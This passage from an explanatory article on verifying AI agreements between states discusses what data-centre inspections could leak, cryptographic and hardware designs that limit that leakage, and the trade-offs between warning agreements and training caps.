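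Daley supports this argument with history rather than data from AI inspections. The missile factory suggests that the cycle is not inevitable, because a more selective sensor there let inspectors check compliance without learning much else. Technology helps if it limits inspectors to the information they need rather than letting them learn more.

### What a data centre would give away

A frontier data centre is easy to see from outside, but it holds many secrets. The most valuable are the weights of its models. A laboratory's methods are also sensitive, including the data it uses and the order in which it trains a model. The chips may also serve paying customers on some days and an intelligence agency or an army on others.

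Daley lists several kinds of information that a monitor might ask for. Each could answer a fair question about compliance and reveal something else.

| Evidence | What it helps to check | What else it could show a rival |
|---|---|---|
| Number of chips and how they connect | Whether a site could carry out a very large run | How fast the state could mobilise its computing power, and where the bottlenecks are |
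| Records of use and breakdowns | Whether the chips did undeclared work | How reliable the equipment is, and when the laboratory runs its experiments |
| Network traffic | Whether the results of secret work left the site | Which sites support military or intelligence work |
| The code and data of a training run | Whether the run matched its declaration | The laboratory's methods, and perhaps the model itself |

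The items in the first two rows would also help anyone planning sabotage, since they show which sites matter most and which parts are hard to replace. Leaked methods would shorten A's response window, which monitoring is meant to protect. In the simplified version of Gan's model, B needs 12.1 months to overtake a paused A. If inspections increased the flow of knowledge from A to B by a quarter, B would need only 10.8 months.

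### Proving a fact without handing over the data

The Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative lists this trade-off among the challenges of verifying AI agreements. Engineers hope to avoid it by giving inspectors answers to their questions without the data behind them. Daley calls this goal *filterability*. Inspectors should receive only what they need to judge compliance, and the inspected state should be able to check what they have collected, kept and passed on.

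The hashes in Cankaya and colleagues' network device partly protect the operator's secrets. They are a cryptographic commitment, which ties the operator to its records without showing inspectors the contents. The device also rewrites spare fields in the operator's data packets and changes the packets' timing, because an operator could hide the results of secret work in those fields or in the tiny gaps between packets. It changes the timing of the hashes too, in case somebody used that to pass the operator's secrets to the inspectors.

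To rewrite the fields, the device needs random numbers that neither side has chosen. A coin-flip protocol can supply them.

1. Each side picks a number and sends the other its hash.
2. Both then reveal their numbers and check them against the hashes.
3. They combine the two numbers into one.

Neither side can change its number after seeing the other's, so neither controls the result.

Cankaya and colleagues do not try to remove messages hidden in the text that users send to a model. They also leave to others the secure facility that would examine the data behind the hashes. That facility would hold everything the hashes were meant to protect, so both states would have to trust its equipment.

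Jointly trusted equipment is hard to build. Cankaya and colleagues cite a survey of ways to check chips for tampering, which found that no single technique gives enough assurance against a highly capable adversary. An attacker could alter the design, change the chip during manufacture or swap a component inside its package, and a software update could not repair the flaw. Cankaya and colleagues' device therefore avoids any processor that both sides must trust.

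Other designs rely on trusted chips and try to protect them. Some Nvidia chips already have a secure area that can run code approved by both sides without revealing either side's data to the other. Scher and Thiergart warn that existing chips may not withstand attacks by a well-resourced state. They also describe a secure processor that would sit beside each AI chip, save snapshots of its memory and compare them with the declared work. An enclosure could destroy the chip if anyone tampered with it. In 2024, they thought that engineers could design and test one version in less than two years and fit it to existing chips, but that most verification methods needed years of research.

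Researchers have shown that some parts of an inspection system can work. Daley mentions recent work that measured and reduced leaks in six limited verification tasks. Nobody has shown that a whole system can keep secrets from a hostile state. Cryptography can limit what one message reveals, but a hostile state would combine the inspectors' findings with what it already knows from satellite images, job advertisements and its own spies' reports.

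A neutral inspectorate could also act as a filter by reporting only whether a state had complied. Coe and Vaynman accept that this would avoid the trade-off in principle. But the CIA penetrated United Nations inspection teams in Iraq, and Chinese officials would probably remember that if the proposed technical body had American staff.

Daley would start testing before governments settle their positions. Specialists from both countries would try to defeat the equipment, measure what it leaked and publish how much uncertainty remained, while keeping the methods of evasion secret. An international group of scientists did similar work on nuclear tests for two decades, and negotiators later used its ideas in the comprehensive test ban treaty. AI would advance too far in that time, so he wants short rounds of tests that might begin unofficially.

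### Warning or a cap

An agreement to give warning asks less of governments than a cap on training, but the inspectors' work is not much easier.

| | Warning | Cap |
|---|---|---|
| What a state gives up | The chance to surprise its rival | The chance to train beyond the limit |
| What counts as cheating | A large run that the state did not declare | Any run above the limit |
| What a successful cheat gains | A head start before the rival reacts | A system that its rival has agreed not to build |
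| What inspectors must do | Find large undeclared runs | Find them, and confirm that declared work stays within the limit |
| What a state can do about cheating | Speed up its own programme, which is already running | Restart its programme, impose sanctions or use force |

In Coe and Vaynman's terms, a warning agreement should need a lower chance of detection than a cap, because cheating brings a smaller reward when a state can simply declare that it wants to train a very large model. But B may also be able to tolerate less access under a warning agreement, because A could immediately use a stolen training method on a large model, which a cap would prohibit.

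If inspectors discover a training run only after the model is finished and copied, the other state learns what happened but has had no warning. To give warning, the joint body would need to receive records during training. A rule about training runs would also not cover some of the danger, because some models gain new abilities by doing more computing when they answer a question.

A leader that thinks its lead will not last has some reason to accept a warning agreement, because it can keep building and will learn early if its rival is about to catch up. If it expects even a small lead to be decisive, it has little reason to announce its next big run, and Daley does not expect it to sign. A cap is harder to accept because the leader has to stop advancing while others get closer, though it might agree if it feared losing control of its own systems. In a conversation published by the Center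 for Humane Technology, the policy researcher Tim Fist said that Google DeepMind, Anthropic and OpenAI all supported having the option of a global slowdown. Supporting the option does not commit them to a slowdown, and they do not speak for the US government.

The state that is behind has more to gain from both agreements, because warning protects it from surprise and a cap gives it time to catch up. It may still refuse, as Khrushchev did, because inspectors would see how far behind it was. Washington would learn from an accurate count of China's chips how well its export controls were working and where to tighten them. A surprisingly high count might lead American investigators to the smugglers. China would probably want some protection against that use, such as a promise not to tighten controls while the agreement lasted.

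Warning of a rival's progress could also make the race worse. Formal models of AI races suggest that proof that a rival is close behind can encourage both sides to cut corners. If a declared run looked decisive, the other side might try to sabotage it before it finished. Declaring only a run's size and date, without test results, would reveal less about a laboratory's progress, but the other side would still know when to hurry.
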